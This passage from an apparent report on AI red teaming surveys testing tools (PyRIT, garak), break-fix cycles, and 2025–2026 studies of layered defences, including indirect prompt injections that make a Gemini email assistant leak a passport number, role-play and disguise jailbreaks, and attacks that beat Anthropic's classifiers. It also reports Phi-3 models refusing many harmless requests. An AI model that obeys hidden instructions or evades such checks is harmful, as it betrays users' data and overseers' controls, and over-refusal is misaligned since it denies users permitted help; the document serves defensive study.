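For the third case, the team tested whether an image generator reproduced stereotypes about men and women. Testers wrote prompts that didn't specify anyone's gender, such as one about a secretary talking to a boss. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. They needed many pictures because this kind of bias shows up in the proportions, not in a single picture of a male boss and a female secretary. If the generator chose the boss's gender evenly at random, 50 pictures would usually contain between 18 and 32 female bosses, so a split of 40 to 10 would be strong evidence of bias, but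 28 to 22 would not be. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four pictures that they call representative but do not give the proportions, so readers can copy the method but can't tell how biased the generator was.

These cases show why the team finds harmful content harder to assess than a security bug. Engineers could reproduce the fault in the video component, explain it and rate its severity. When a model produces something harmful, the team may not know how often the same prompt would produce harmful content again, why it worked, which other prompts would work, or whether everyone would consider the result harmful.

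### How much 50 attempts can tell

A team can estimate how often one prompt fails by repeating it. Suppose that the prompt causes a failure with probability *p* each time and that the attempts are independent, so one result does not affect the next. A single attempt passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

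1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a prompt fails 2 percent of the time, a single attempt has a 98 percent chance of missing the problem, and 50 attempts still have about a 36 percent chance of missing it.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 50 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 29 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 |

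A team can use the same formula to interpret 50 attempts without a failure. Setting (1 − *p*)^50 equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 5.8 percent. A prompt with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 50 times, so the team can rule out rates above 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence, but not lower rates. The result would be compatible with a 5 percent failure rate, for example, which would mean 5,000 failures a day for an email assistant handling 100,000 similar messages daily.

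This limit applies only to the prompts that the team sampled. Fifty attempts at one wording measure how often that wording causes a failure on that version of the model, with those settings. A slightly different wording might cause a failure nine times out of ten. A team could instead draw 50 different prompts at random from a large collection and estimate the average failure rate for the collection. But an attacker keeps changing the wording until something works rather than picking prompts at random, and the team can't work out from that average how long this will take.

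The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises every failure. If a reviewer or an automatic judge notices only half of them, 50 attempts with no recorded failure rule out only failure rates above about 12 percent. Successive replies in one conversation are also not independent. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that one offensive reply made the next more likely, so 50 replies from five conversations carry less information than 50 separate attempts.

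### What PyRIT and garak automate

Nearly 3,000 attempts at one prompt are too many for a person to type, let alone for each of several hundred prompts. Microsoft's team wrote PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, to automate this kind of work. Like Counterfit, it began as a set of single-use scripts, and by October 2024 it had six components.

A tester starts with a dataset of prompts. Converters then change each prompt, for example by translating, rephrasing or encoding it, or by turning it into a picture of text. The target component sends the result to the system under test. It can also place the text in an email or on a web page that the system will read later, to test for indirect prompt injection. A scorer judges the reply using a fixed rule, a classifier or another language model. Memory stores the original prompt, the converted prompt and the reply so a colleague can check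 them afterwards. The orchestrator runs all of this in order. It can send prompts one at a time, or it can have an attacking model hold a conversation with the system under test and change its approach after each reply.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried the attacking model on Gandalf, a public game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. The game has ten levels of increasing difficulty, and they report success on the first four. Their transcripts also show mistakes by an automatic scorer. In one conversation on the second level, the chatbot only listed the distinct letters in the password, and the scorer recorded a success. On the third level, the chatbot left a letter out, and the scorer accepted that as well. A person could easily have guessed the rest, so the chatbot had leaked its secret. But the scorer checked only whether the reply seemed to contain a password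 and could not check whether the password was right, so a count of extracted passwords based on its verdicts would have been too high.

NVIDIA's garak works more like a scanner. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) compares the tool to Nmap, a program that security staff use to find the machines and services on a network. The user chooses a model and a set of probes. Each probe looks for one kind of vulnerability and may send thousands of prompts in a run. Components called buffs vary the prompts, and detectors examine the replies.

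Some detectors can be quite exact. One probe asks for programming help, and its detector looks up any software package the model recommends in a public index to check that it exists. If the model invents a package, an attacker could publish malicious code under that name and wait for people to install it. Other detectors search for telltale phrases, which works only for attacks that somebody has seen before, or recognise abuse with classifiers, which make mistakes. Garak's final report lists the most successful probes first. Users can group the results under different taxonomies, and the grouping changes which problems look most serious.

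Lopez Munoz and colleagues advertise PyRIT's wider range. It also handled images, sound and languages other than English, while garak's probes were only in English in mid-2024. A bigger limit for a company with a finished product is that garak tests only what a model can be made to write, so a scan wouldn't have found the outdated video component. Derczynski and colleagues tell users to check for unsafe code execution or poor access controls by other means.

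The software cannot decide what counts as a failure, so people still have to. Derczynski and colleagues argue that a model without a policy has no failures, because nobody has specified what it should refuse. A violent paragraph may be a fault in a homework helper but the intended output of a tool for crime writers. The team also has to identify for itself which concerns to test for, such as risks to grieving users.

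People also judge the replies that are harder to assess. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models are good enough at recognising hate speech or explicit sexual content but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. A language model may rate a recipe for a dangerous substance as harmful because it sounds technical, even though a chemist would see that the recipe could not work. In several operations the red team had to bring in specialists because neither its own staff nor a model could assess the danger.

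Red teamers read a lot of disturbing material, and automation can't eliminate all of this exposure because someone has to check the automated scorers. Bullwinkel and colleagues want red teams to let staff step away when they need to and to offer them mental health support.

### Breaking and repairing Phi-3

In a break-fix cycle, one team attacks a system, another repairs it, and the first team attacks again. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft used this method on the Phi-3 models before releasing them that year. The developers collected examples of good and bad replies, trained the model on them, and ran standard safety tests to choose a candidate. They then gave the candidate to the red team, which worked separately. Its findings went into new training examples, and the cycle started again.

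The red team tested for a "low-skilled adversary," who just asks for harmful content, and an "intermediate adversary," who uses known encodings and jailbreaks from the internet. Both made single requests and held conversations of five or eight turns. PyRIT sent most of the prompts and scored the replies, and the testers checked and corrected its scores by hand. The testers ran the intermediate adversary's conversations themselves. Lopez Munoz and colleagues report that the whole effort took six weeks and covered 15 categories of harm.

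After several rounds, the models produced on average 75 percent less harmful content in reply to a set of the red team's prompts. This is good evidence that the repairs worked against the attacks the team had found, but weaker evidence about other attacks, because the team's findings had also shaped the training examples. A model may learn to refuse familiar requests without becoming much safer in general. Microsoft notes that ordinary users would see lower percentages of harmful content, both before and after the repairs, because the team wrote its prompts to elicit such content.

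As a side effect of the repairs, the Phi-3 models refused some harmless requests. XSTest is a public test with 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 harmless ones that look suspicious. Phi-3-small refused 96.5 percent of the harmful prompts, but it also refused 26.4 percent of the harmless ones. Meta's Llama 3, a competing model, refused 81.5 percent of the harmful prompts and only 2.4 percent of the harmless ones. A company that measured only harmful replies would prefer Phi-3-small, but its customers might well prefer Llama 3 because it refuses fewer harmless requests. Phi-3-medium refused slightly fewer harmful prompts than Llama 3 and five times as many harmless ones, so the Phi-3 report understates the difference when it describes Llama 3 as slightly better.

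In August 2024 Microsoft announced the Phi-3.5 models, which handled more languages than earlier Phi models. Fluent speakers tested one of them, Phi-3.5-MoE, in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks in all four. But when testers used role-play over several turns, it produced sexual and violent material, fake news and hate speech in every language, including English. Bullwinkel and colleagues later described the operation as a pleasant surprise because the English safety training had carried over to the other languages. They did not mention the role-play results, which are more useful to anyone building on the model.

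The episode shows that a break-fix cycle can remove the failures the red team brings to the developers, but a different approach may still succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept this and want repeated rounds to make attacks more expensive rather than impossible. Because a repair can introduce new risks, they suggest that purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together continuously, might be more effective.

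### OpenAI and Anthropic on method

Two other developers published accounts of their methods in 2024. In June, Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) surveyed the approaches the company had tried. In November, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) described how OpenAI works with outside experts.

OpenAI's paper gives more detail on how to run a campaign. The company first chooses testers who can answer its open questions about a new system. For GPT-4 it wanted people who knew about natural science and cybersecurity, while for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. Next it decides which version the testers will see, and each choice has drawbacks. An early version without safeguards shows the worst the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by the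 release. A version with all the safeguards is closer to what customers will get. Only the released product fully matches their experience, but customers already have it by the time testing starts.

How testers get access also affects what they find. An API lets them send prompts in bulk, while the product's normal interface makes them behave more like customers. OpenAI asks testers to record each prompt and the model's reply, along with a category, a risk level and the reason for that level. This format covers less than Microsoft's ontology, which also names the weakness and the kind of person the tester imitates, but outside specialists in law or medicine can probably fill it in more easily.

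Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of an early DALL-E system got around its ban on sexual images by describing things that look like the forbidden content, and that OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. They also report that testers of GPT-4o, a model that can talk, found that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Nobody had expected this fault, so no benchmark existed for it. OpenAI then built a test that detects when the voice departs from the approved one.

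Anthropic covers a wider range of methods in less depth. It works with Thorn, a child safety organisation, and with other specialist groups on subjects such as elections and extremism. It tests for national security risks with experts in weapons and cyberattacks. It tested in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay with a Singapore government agency. It also runs an automated break-fix cycle, in which it uses one model to generate attacks and trains another to resist them.

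Both companies turn the failures they find into automatic tests. An expert finds a failure by hand, a language model writes hundreds or thousands of variations, and the company can run the resulting test on every new version. These tests save money and keep old faults from coming back unnoticed. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write variations of testers' prompts. Microsoft instead leaves standard safety tests to other teams so that its red team can look for harms that no test yet covers.

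Such tests become less useful over time. Derczynski and colleagues point out that developers train against known prompts, sometimes without realising it because the prompts have spread across the web. Scores then improve while the test becomes a worse guide to current attacks. Variations on an old failure also stay close to it, so a company that spends its whole budget on automatic tests will get better only at detecting problems it already knows about.

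Ahmad and colleagues claim that outside testers make the results more trustworthy by reducing conflicts of interest. This is only partly convincing, since OpenAI still chooses the testers, the model version and the instructions. They also acknowledge that external testing costs more than many smaller organisations can afford, that early access may give a tester an advantage in research or business, and that fewer people will be able to tell whether an answer is dangerous as models become more expert. They conclude by calling for outsiders to set thresholds, which would limit a developer's freedom to decide which findings are acceptable. Anthropic asks governments to fund technical standards and support a system for certifying professional red teams.

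### The critics, and how well the red teams answer them

Feffer and Sinha, who warned in 2024 that red teaming could become "security theater", examined six exercises run by companies or at a hacker conference. They found no agreed way of reporting such exercises. Only three led to public examples of harmful behaviour. Organisers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what the experts cost. The choice of testers also influenced the findings, because crowdworkers with little time kept to easy attacks.

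Six cases from public reports are not a representative sample, and they are better evidence of what red teams disclose than of how well they test. But outsiders need that disclosure to tell a serious exercise from one done for show, so the criticism holds even if the unpublished testing is excellent.

The companies have accepted some of this criticism. In its paper, OpenAI cites Feffer and Sinha and agrees that red teaming is no cure-all. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" and offer their ontology as a step towards standard reports. But Microsoft's own case studies answer only some of the questions that Feffer and Sinha want every exercise to answer. The video case does fairly well, with a clear threat, a named weakness and two repairs, though it doesn't include the cost of the work or a second attack on the repaired system. The image generator case does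 badly because it gives no model version, acceptable level of bias, result or repair. The ontology has no place for most of these details, so another company could fill it in completely and readers still couldn't judge the product.

Majumdar, who also helped write garak, and his colleagues make a broader objection in their 2025 paper. They accept testing models as one level of red teaming but want a second level that follows a system from the first idea through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. At the maintenance stage, for example, the team would ask whether anyone would notice a slow decline in the quality of the answers. At retirement, it would ask what happens to stored data and to people who have come to depend on the system.

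Microsoft already attacks whole applications, and its paper is cited in support of the complaint by Majumdar and colleagues that red teams concentrate too much on models. But Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine more than the application. Microsoft's testers checked how a chatbot answers a person in distress. Test conversations cannot settle whether lonely people come to rely on the chatbot after six months, or whether the company should offer it to them at all, and the case covers neither question.

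But their own proposal is untested. They present no exercise in which the broader method found something a product test had missed. They admit that it would require departments to cooperate in new ways, that the necessary tools do not exist, and that lessons from ordinary security may not apply to systems that behave partly at random. A small company that tried to follow all seven stages might have no time left to attack its own product.

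A third criticism is that people tend to compare attack success rates (the share of attack attempts that reach a stated goal under stated conditions) while ignoring the conditions. Anthropic observes that developers use different techniques for the same threat, and apply even the same technique in different ways, which makes it hard to compare the safety of their systems. Derczynski and colleagues call it "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, since each user sets up the scan differently.

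The repeated-attempts formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two teams test the same model with attack prompts that each work 2 percent of the time. One team tries each prompt once and reports a success rate of 2 percent. The other tries each prompt 50 times, counts it as a success if any attempt works, and reports 64 percent. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Results also depend on the judge, and Ganguli and colleagues found that their reviewers disagreed about which attacks had succeeded.

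Small samples also make results hard to interpret. Derczynski and colleagues had an attacking model talk to several others, and they report that 2.9 percent of GPT-4's replies were toxic, compared with 1.0 percent for the older GPT-3.5. With 20 conversations of five exchanges for each model, that is about three toxic replies against one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A team can avoid most of these problems by giving every model the same prompts, number of attempts and judge. Microsoft's red team did something like this when it also ran its Phi-3 tests on models from Google, Meta and Mistral. The comparison still favoured Phi-3, because its developers had trained it against the red team's findings for several rounds and the other companies had not done so with their models. A fairer comparison would use attacks that none of the developers had seen.

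## 2025: how well layered defences hold against attackers who adapt

Microsoft had recommended layers of defence since 2023 but had published little on how much protection they give together. In 2025 Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others tested this with adaptive attackers, who know about a defence and adapt their attacks to get past it.

### What each layer does and costs

A request to the email assistant can pass through six layers, the last of which keeps working after the user has her answer.

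The first layer is account checks. The application requires users to sign in, and it may also verify a phone number or payment card, limit requests per hour, and block people whose accounts the company has closed. Ordinary software enforces these checks, so clever wording doesn't get an attacker past them. They make it harder to send thousands of attempts anonymously, but they don't stop a patient attacker with a clean account or a stranger whose email reaches a legitimate user's mailbox. They also inconvenience everyone, and some honest customers will leave rather than give a phone number.

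Next, an input classifier examines the user's question and the retrieved emails before they reach the model. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest, run by Microsoft researchers, in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. The text classifiers in the contest caught only 60 to 68 percent of the attacks, because many malicious emails read like normal office messages. A language model instructed to judge each email caught 99.4 percent, but a company that uses one has to pay for a second model to read every message. The organisers set each classifier to flag fewer than 5 percent of harmless emails in a calibration set, but someone who gets 100 harmless emails a day could still see several false alarms daily.

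The developer can use the system prompt to tell the model how to treat untrusted text, which adds only a few lines for the model to process. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested two such texts on Google's Gemini. A description of the attacks with examples, placed before the retrieved text, helped only a little. A warning not to reveal private information, placed after the retrieved text, helped much more. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to position, although the two texts also differed in content. But the warning can also block legitimate requests. An assistant told never to reveal private details can't send a passport number to a travel agent when the user wants it to.

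Safety training is part of the model itself, so a company that rents a model gets whatever protection the developer has built in. The training stops many forbidden requests and hidden instructions, but it works better on familiar attacks than on new ones. It can also make a model refuse harmless requests, as happened with Phi-3.

An output classifier checks the reply, so it can catch a failure without recognising the attack that caused it. Waiting for the full reply would delay every answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic classifier that rescores the reply after every token (a word or part of a word) and can cut it off in the middle. Output classifiers can miss replies in code, and they can't recognise text that is harmful only because it is false, such as a wrong bank account number in a summary. The software around the classifier has to work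 too. In Anthropic's tests, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which made one attacker seem to have beaten the whole system.

Monitoring means looking for patterns across many requests. One blocked request means little, but 200 from the same account in one evening probably mean somebody is trying to get past the defences, and staff can then suspend the account or retrain the classifier. Monitoring comes too late if the first attempt succeeds. It also needs people on duty, and the company has to keep its customers' conversations and sometimes read them, which some customers won't accept.

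### Why the layers may not multiply

Suppose that an application has three layers and that each stops 90 percent of attacks. If the layers are independent, getting past one doesn't change the chance of getting past the next, and the share of attacks that passes all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that an attack that passes the first layer has an even chance of passing each of the others. The share becomes

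0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 percent.

That is 25 times as many attacks. A team has to test the layers together to be sure of seeing the difference, because each layer might still stop 90 percent of all attacks on its own.

The difference matters more when the attacker can keep trying. Over 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 percent, for the independent layers and 1 − 0.975^100, or about 92 percent, for the dependent ones.

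| | Independent layers | Dependent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that get through | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | 10% | 92% |
| Attempts needed for an even chance of success | 693 | 28 |
| Average number of attempts per success | 1,000 | 40 |

Both columns are calculated as if the attempts were independent. Adaptive attackers will usually do better than this because they can learn from their failures.

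As NIST had warned, layers built on similar models may fail together. Such models are trained on much the same material, so wording that is unfamiliar to one is likely to be unfamiliar to the other. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information out of Anthropic's models. It compared two classifiers, both language models that Anthropic had trained for the task, with a probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity. The two classifiers tended to rate the same exchanges as suspicious, and combining them improved only modestly on either one. The probe's ratings overlapped less with those of the larger classifier, and that pair stopped many more attacks than either did alone. The probe had been trained on the same kind of examples as the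 classifiers, so the benefit probably came from giving it a different kind of evidence.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that attackers will find a model's internal activity harder to manipulate than its output. This may be right, but tests on recorded attacks can't confirm it, because the people who wrote those attacks weren't trying to fool a probe that reads internal activity.

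Changing an attack to get past one layer can also make it less effective against another. In the email contest, the attacks that the detectors caught were considerably better at making the assistant act than the ones they missed. Blunt commands are effective but easy to spot, and making them subtle enough to get past a detector may leave them too weak to work on the assistant. Disguising a request also makes the answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, a set of hard science questions in two kinds of disguise, its accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and to 32.3 percent with the other. Multiplying pass rates can therefore overstate the danger as well as understate it.

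### Google's tests on Gemini

Shi and colleagues built a test assistant on Gemini that could read and send email or read and update calendar events. Each test conversation contained an invented secret, such as a passport number. The user asked the assistant to summarise an email or meeting invitation in which the attacker had hidden instructions. An attack counted as a success only if Gemini made a working call to the email or calendar function and passed the secret to the attacker.

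The attacker could not see the conversation, so the same text had to work in many conversations. Three programs wrote such texts and refined them by trying them on Gemini. The researchers then tested each program's best text on 500 new conversations. When Gemini 2.0 had no defences, at least one program succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in every setting, and a highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

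Shi and colleagues next tested eight defences, first with unchanged attacks written against the undefended model, and then by letting the programs attack each defended model directly. Across the 24 combinations of three programs and eight defences, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 and worse in the other eight. They suspect that some defences give the attacking program confusing feedback without making the model any safer. A team that runs only adaptive tests can therefore also overestimate a defence, so it needs both kinds of test.

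For Gemini 2.5, Google added successful attacks, paired with safe replies, to the training data. The researchers then ran 1,799 prompts with attacks written for Gemini 2.0. These had succeeded 92 percent of the time on the old model and succeeded only 18 percent of the time on the new one. When the programs could adapt to Gemini 2.5, the results were much less reassuring:

| Setting | Attacking program | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 |
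|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search (random-looking tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89 to 42 percent, a drop of 47 percentage points (the report mistakenly calls it about 47 percent). Training nearly eliminated the attacks that look like gibberish but did far less against persuasive sentences, particularly in the calendar setting, where training had not covered the function under attack. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped at the 18 percent figure.

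They also tested two layers together, using TAP in the calendar setting. With the warning in the prompt, TAP's success rate was 10.8 percent on Gemini 2.0. With safety training alone, it was 94.6 percent on Gemini 2.5, and adding the warning to the trained model lowered it to 6.2 percent. Independent layers would have given about 10 percent, the product of the two separate rates, so the combination did slightly better. However, the comparison mixes two models, and most of the protection clearly came from the warning.

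Developers may need more than a one-sentence warning in the prompt. Shi and colleagues think the warning probably suits their simple test, in which the attacker needs only one extra action from the model, and may do worse against longer attacks. However, they tested the model without the further safeguards in Google's products.

Google had been running such tests since early 2024. Over that time Gemini became far more capable, but its resistance to hidden instructions didn't improve as much, and some versions that followed instructions better were easier to attack. A company therefore can't count on its next model upgrade to prevent these attacks.

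### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

In October 2025 a group including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a wider test, of 12 recent defences, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Some defences added instructions to the prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some put a separate filter around it, and some relied on a secret hidden from the attacker. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found that attacks almost never succeeded. When attackers could adapt to each defence, more than 90 percent of attacks succeeded against most of the 12. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who did better as a group than an automated search. The researchers checked the successes by hand.

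The result is a serious problem for anyone who buys a defence based on its published score. Most of the original scores came from tests using fixed collections of old attacks, or general attack programs that nobody had adjusted to the defence. The scores were probably accurate for those attacks, but they did not predict what a determined attacker could do.

But the study shows little about how much work it takes to beat each defence. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much work that would take. They also used each defence's own test, so the success rates can't be used to rank the 12 defences. They mostly studied one defence at a time, though they report that combining several filters did not solve the problem. They would still use filters, which are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks,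 but the filters raised more false alarms than the other defences.

The email contest gives somewhat better evidence on combined layers. Its participants knew which defences they faced, and in one setting had to get past all of them at once. They made 461,640 attempts over two phases, and the organisers strengthened the defences in between. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that stacking the defences significantly reduced the number of successful attacks. About 29,000 different prompts made the assistant call its email function, but only about 3,000 of these also evaded the defences in place.

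The organisers later replayed attacks from the contest on other models. Of these attacks, 47 percent succeeded against GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and 32 percent against Meta SecAlign, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. Attacks in earlier benchmarks had succeeded against Meta SecAlign less than 5 percent of the time. That gap supports the findings of Nasr and colleagues. The benchmarks contained at most about 1,000 attacks, many of them from templates.

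### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of a layered defence under attack. It wanted to stop universal jailbreaks in the field of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it. It used these examples to train an input classifier and an output classifier.

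Sharma and colleagues then invited outsiders to attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of 4,720 hours on it (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions, in at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports met this standard, although nine got answers to more than six questions. The better reports often exploited the scoring rather than the defence, for example with replies that scored well because they were very long.

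The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The test showed that classifiers can be very hard to beat when they are allowed to refuse that many ordinary requests.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts and added one layer at a time:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Share that got past the newest layer |
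|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | – |
| Safety training | 14% | 88% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% | 14% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 25% |

Each figure in the last column is a success rate divided by the one above it. The output classifier faced the attacks that the input classifier had missed, so we cannot judge from its weaker result in that column which classifier is better alone. The starting rate of 16 percent is low, probably because people had changed the meaning of their questions to slip past the classifiers.

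An improved version was much more practical. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 computer-generated attacks. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Running the model with them took 23.7 percent more computing, and refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. That rise was about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. If the true increase is that large, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse 3,800 more of them daily.

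In February 2025 Anthropic put a system with these classifiers online for a week and invited everyone to attack it. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic points out that the demo was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not use the monitoring it would use in a product. These points are fair, and they show that the demo tested only some of the layers. But the five days of resistance are not very strong evidence that the defences hold, because Anthropic announced the cash prizes only on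 the third day.

### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed a weakness in checking inputs and outputs separately. An attacker could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the model to word its reply so that it looked harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues built a classifier that reads the question and the reply together. It worked better but needed more computing power, so they put a lighter check in front of it to pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, this check is the probe, which passes on about 5.5 percent of traffic.

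Paid testers attacked each version. An attack counted as a high-risk failure if it got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model.

| Version | High-risk failures | Attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and reply | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
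| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings are large and convincing. Anthropic estimates that the final version would add only about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also says refusals fell by 87 percent, but that is the drop from 0.38 percent in early 2025 to the new 0.05 percent. The rebuilt 2025 design refused just 0.073 percent, so the new architecture explains little of the fall.

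The evidence for better protection is weaker than it looks in the table, because there were so few failures. If the final version were no safer than the one before it, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one failure about 48 percent of the time. The 2025 design would have roughly a 12 percent chance of the same result. Both figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. This test can't establish that the final version is the safest of the four, though it may well be.

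No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers and against the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5. The attack was flagged a great many times while it searched for a way through, so they recommend that companies monitor requests in batches as well as one at a time.

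This finding qualifies both the optimistic and the pessimistic results of 2025. The classifiers failed, but beating them set off repeated alarms, and a company watching for those would have had a chance to stop the attacker before he finished. Anthropic left this kind of monitoring out of its demo, but it may be the layer that matters most against such an attack.

### Making an attack cost more than it yields

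Microsoft's red team had expected something like this. The last of the eight lessons that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in January 2025 is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. According to theoretical work they cite, if a model has any chance of producing a given text, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. Training can make such prompts harder to find but can't remove them. So they borrow ordinary computer security's aim of making a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. Microsoft's blog post about the paper gives business leaders the same advice.

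Bullwinkel and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers exploited widely in the early 2000s. Programmers never eliminated it, but layers of protection and safer habits made it much less of a problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues hope the same will happen with prompt injection, and they also want laws that deter attackers and require good security practice. But they admitted that attackers still needed few resources to jailbreak most models.

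Defenders aim to make a successful attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success costs *c*/*p* on average. Suppose an attempt costs one cent. If the layers are independent and let through 0.1 percent of attempts, a success costs $10 on average. If they are dependent and let through 2.5 percent, it costs 40 cents. An attack that wins a password worth $50 is profitable in both cases.

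Now suppose that monitoring closes an account after ten blocked attempts and that a new verified account costs the attacker $20. A thousand attempts use up about 100 accounts, or $2,000, and 40 attempts use up four, or $80. In both cases the attack now costs more than it earns, even though the classifiers are no better. Account checks and monitoring stop few attacks by themselves, but they can make each attempt much more expensive, which is a good reason to pay for them.

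The calculation fails if the attacker can practise somewhere else. The stranger who sends the malicious email can buy his own subscription to the same assistant, or a similar model, refine the text there until it works, and then send it to 100,000 people. Google's researchers produced highly effective texts for less than $10, which is about a hundredth of a cent per recipient. They designed their tests around reusable attacks for this reason. Counting failed attempts on one account won't reveal such an attack, though a defender can still spot the mass mailing.

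Some attackers also don't weigh the effort of an attack against the reward. Participants in Anthropic's demo spent about 3,700 hours competing for $55,000 in prizes, or roughly $15 an hour, and nearly all of them won nothing. People attack these systems out of curiosity, for reputation or to do harm, and making attacks harder deters them less than it deters a thief.

The approach is weakest when a single success would be a catastrophe, because the condition compares the attacker's costs only with the attacker's gains, and the victim's losses may be far greater. A 10 percent chance that one of 100 attempts succeeds might be tolerable if the result is a rude reply, but it would be unacceptable if the result is usable instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands.

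Anthropic responds that building a weapon takes many steps, so one leaked reply is not yet a disaster. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which the attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting ten detailed answers would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. They acknowledge that the model treats the steps as independent. A universal jailbreak breaks that assumption because a method that works on one question also works on the others, and the attacker's chance could then be close to 100 percent. For this reason, Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, and the single one found in its public demo matters more than the thousands of attempts that failed.

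An email assistant can't do that kind of damage, but one hidden instruction may be enough to make it send out a confidential file, which nobody can get back. For such cases, Bullwinkel and colleagues give stricter advice than in their lesson on costs. Like NIST, they tell developers to expect the worst from a model that takes in untrusted text and to assume it will reveal any private information in the same input. A developer who accepts this has to set limits outside the model on what the assistant can read and do.

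## 2025 to 2026: agents with tools, and controls outside the model

A chatbot that follows an attacker's instructions can mislead the person who reads its answer. An agent that does so can also send emails, run programs or change records, possibly before anyone has read its output. As companies gave their products these abilities in 2025, the red teams' advice shifted from the text a model produces to the actions that the surrounding software allows.

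### Microsoft's agent taxonomy of April 2025

In April 2025 Microsoft published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail, a successor to its 2019 list of machine learning failures. The red team began with tests of the company's own agents. It then asked other Microsoft groups to vet the draft and interviewed outside developers building agents.

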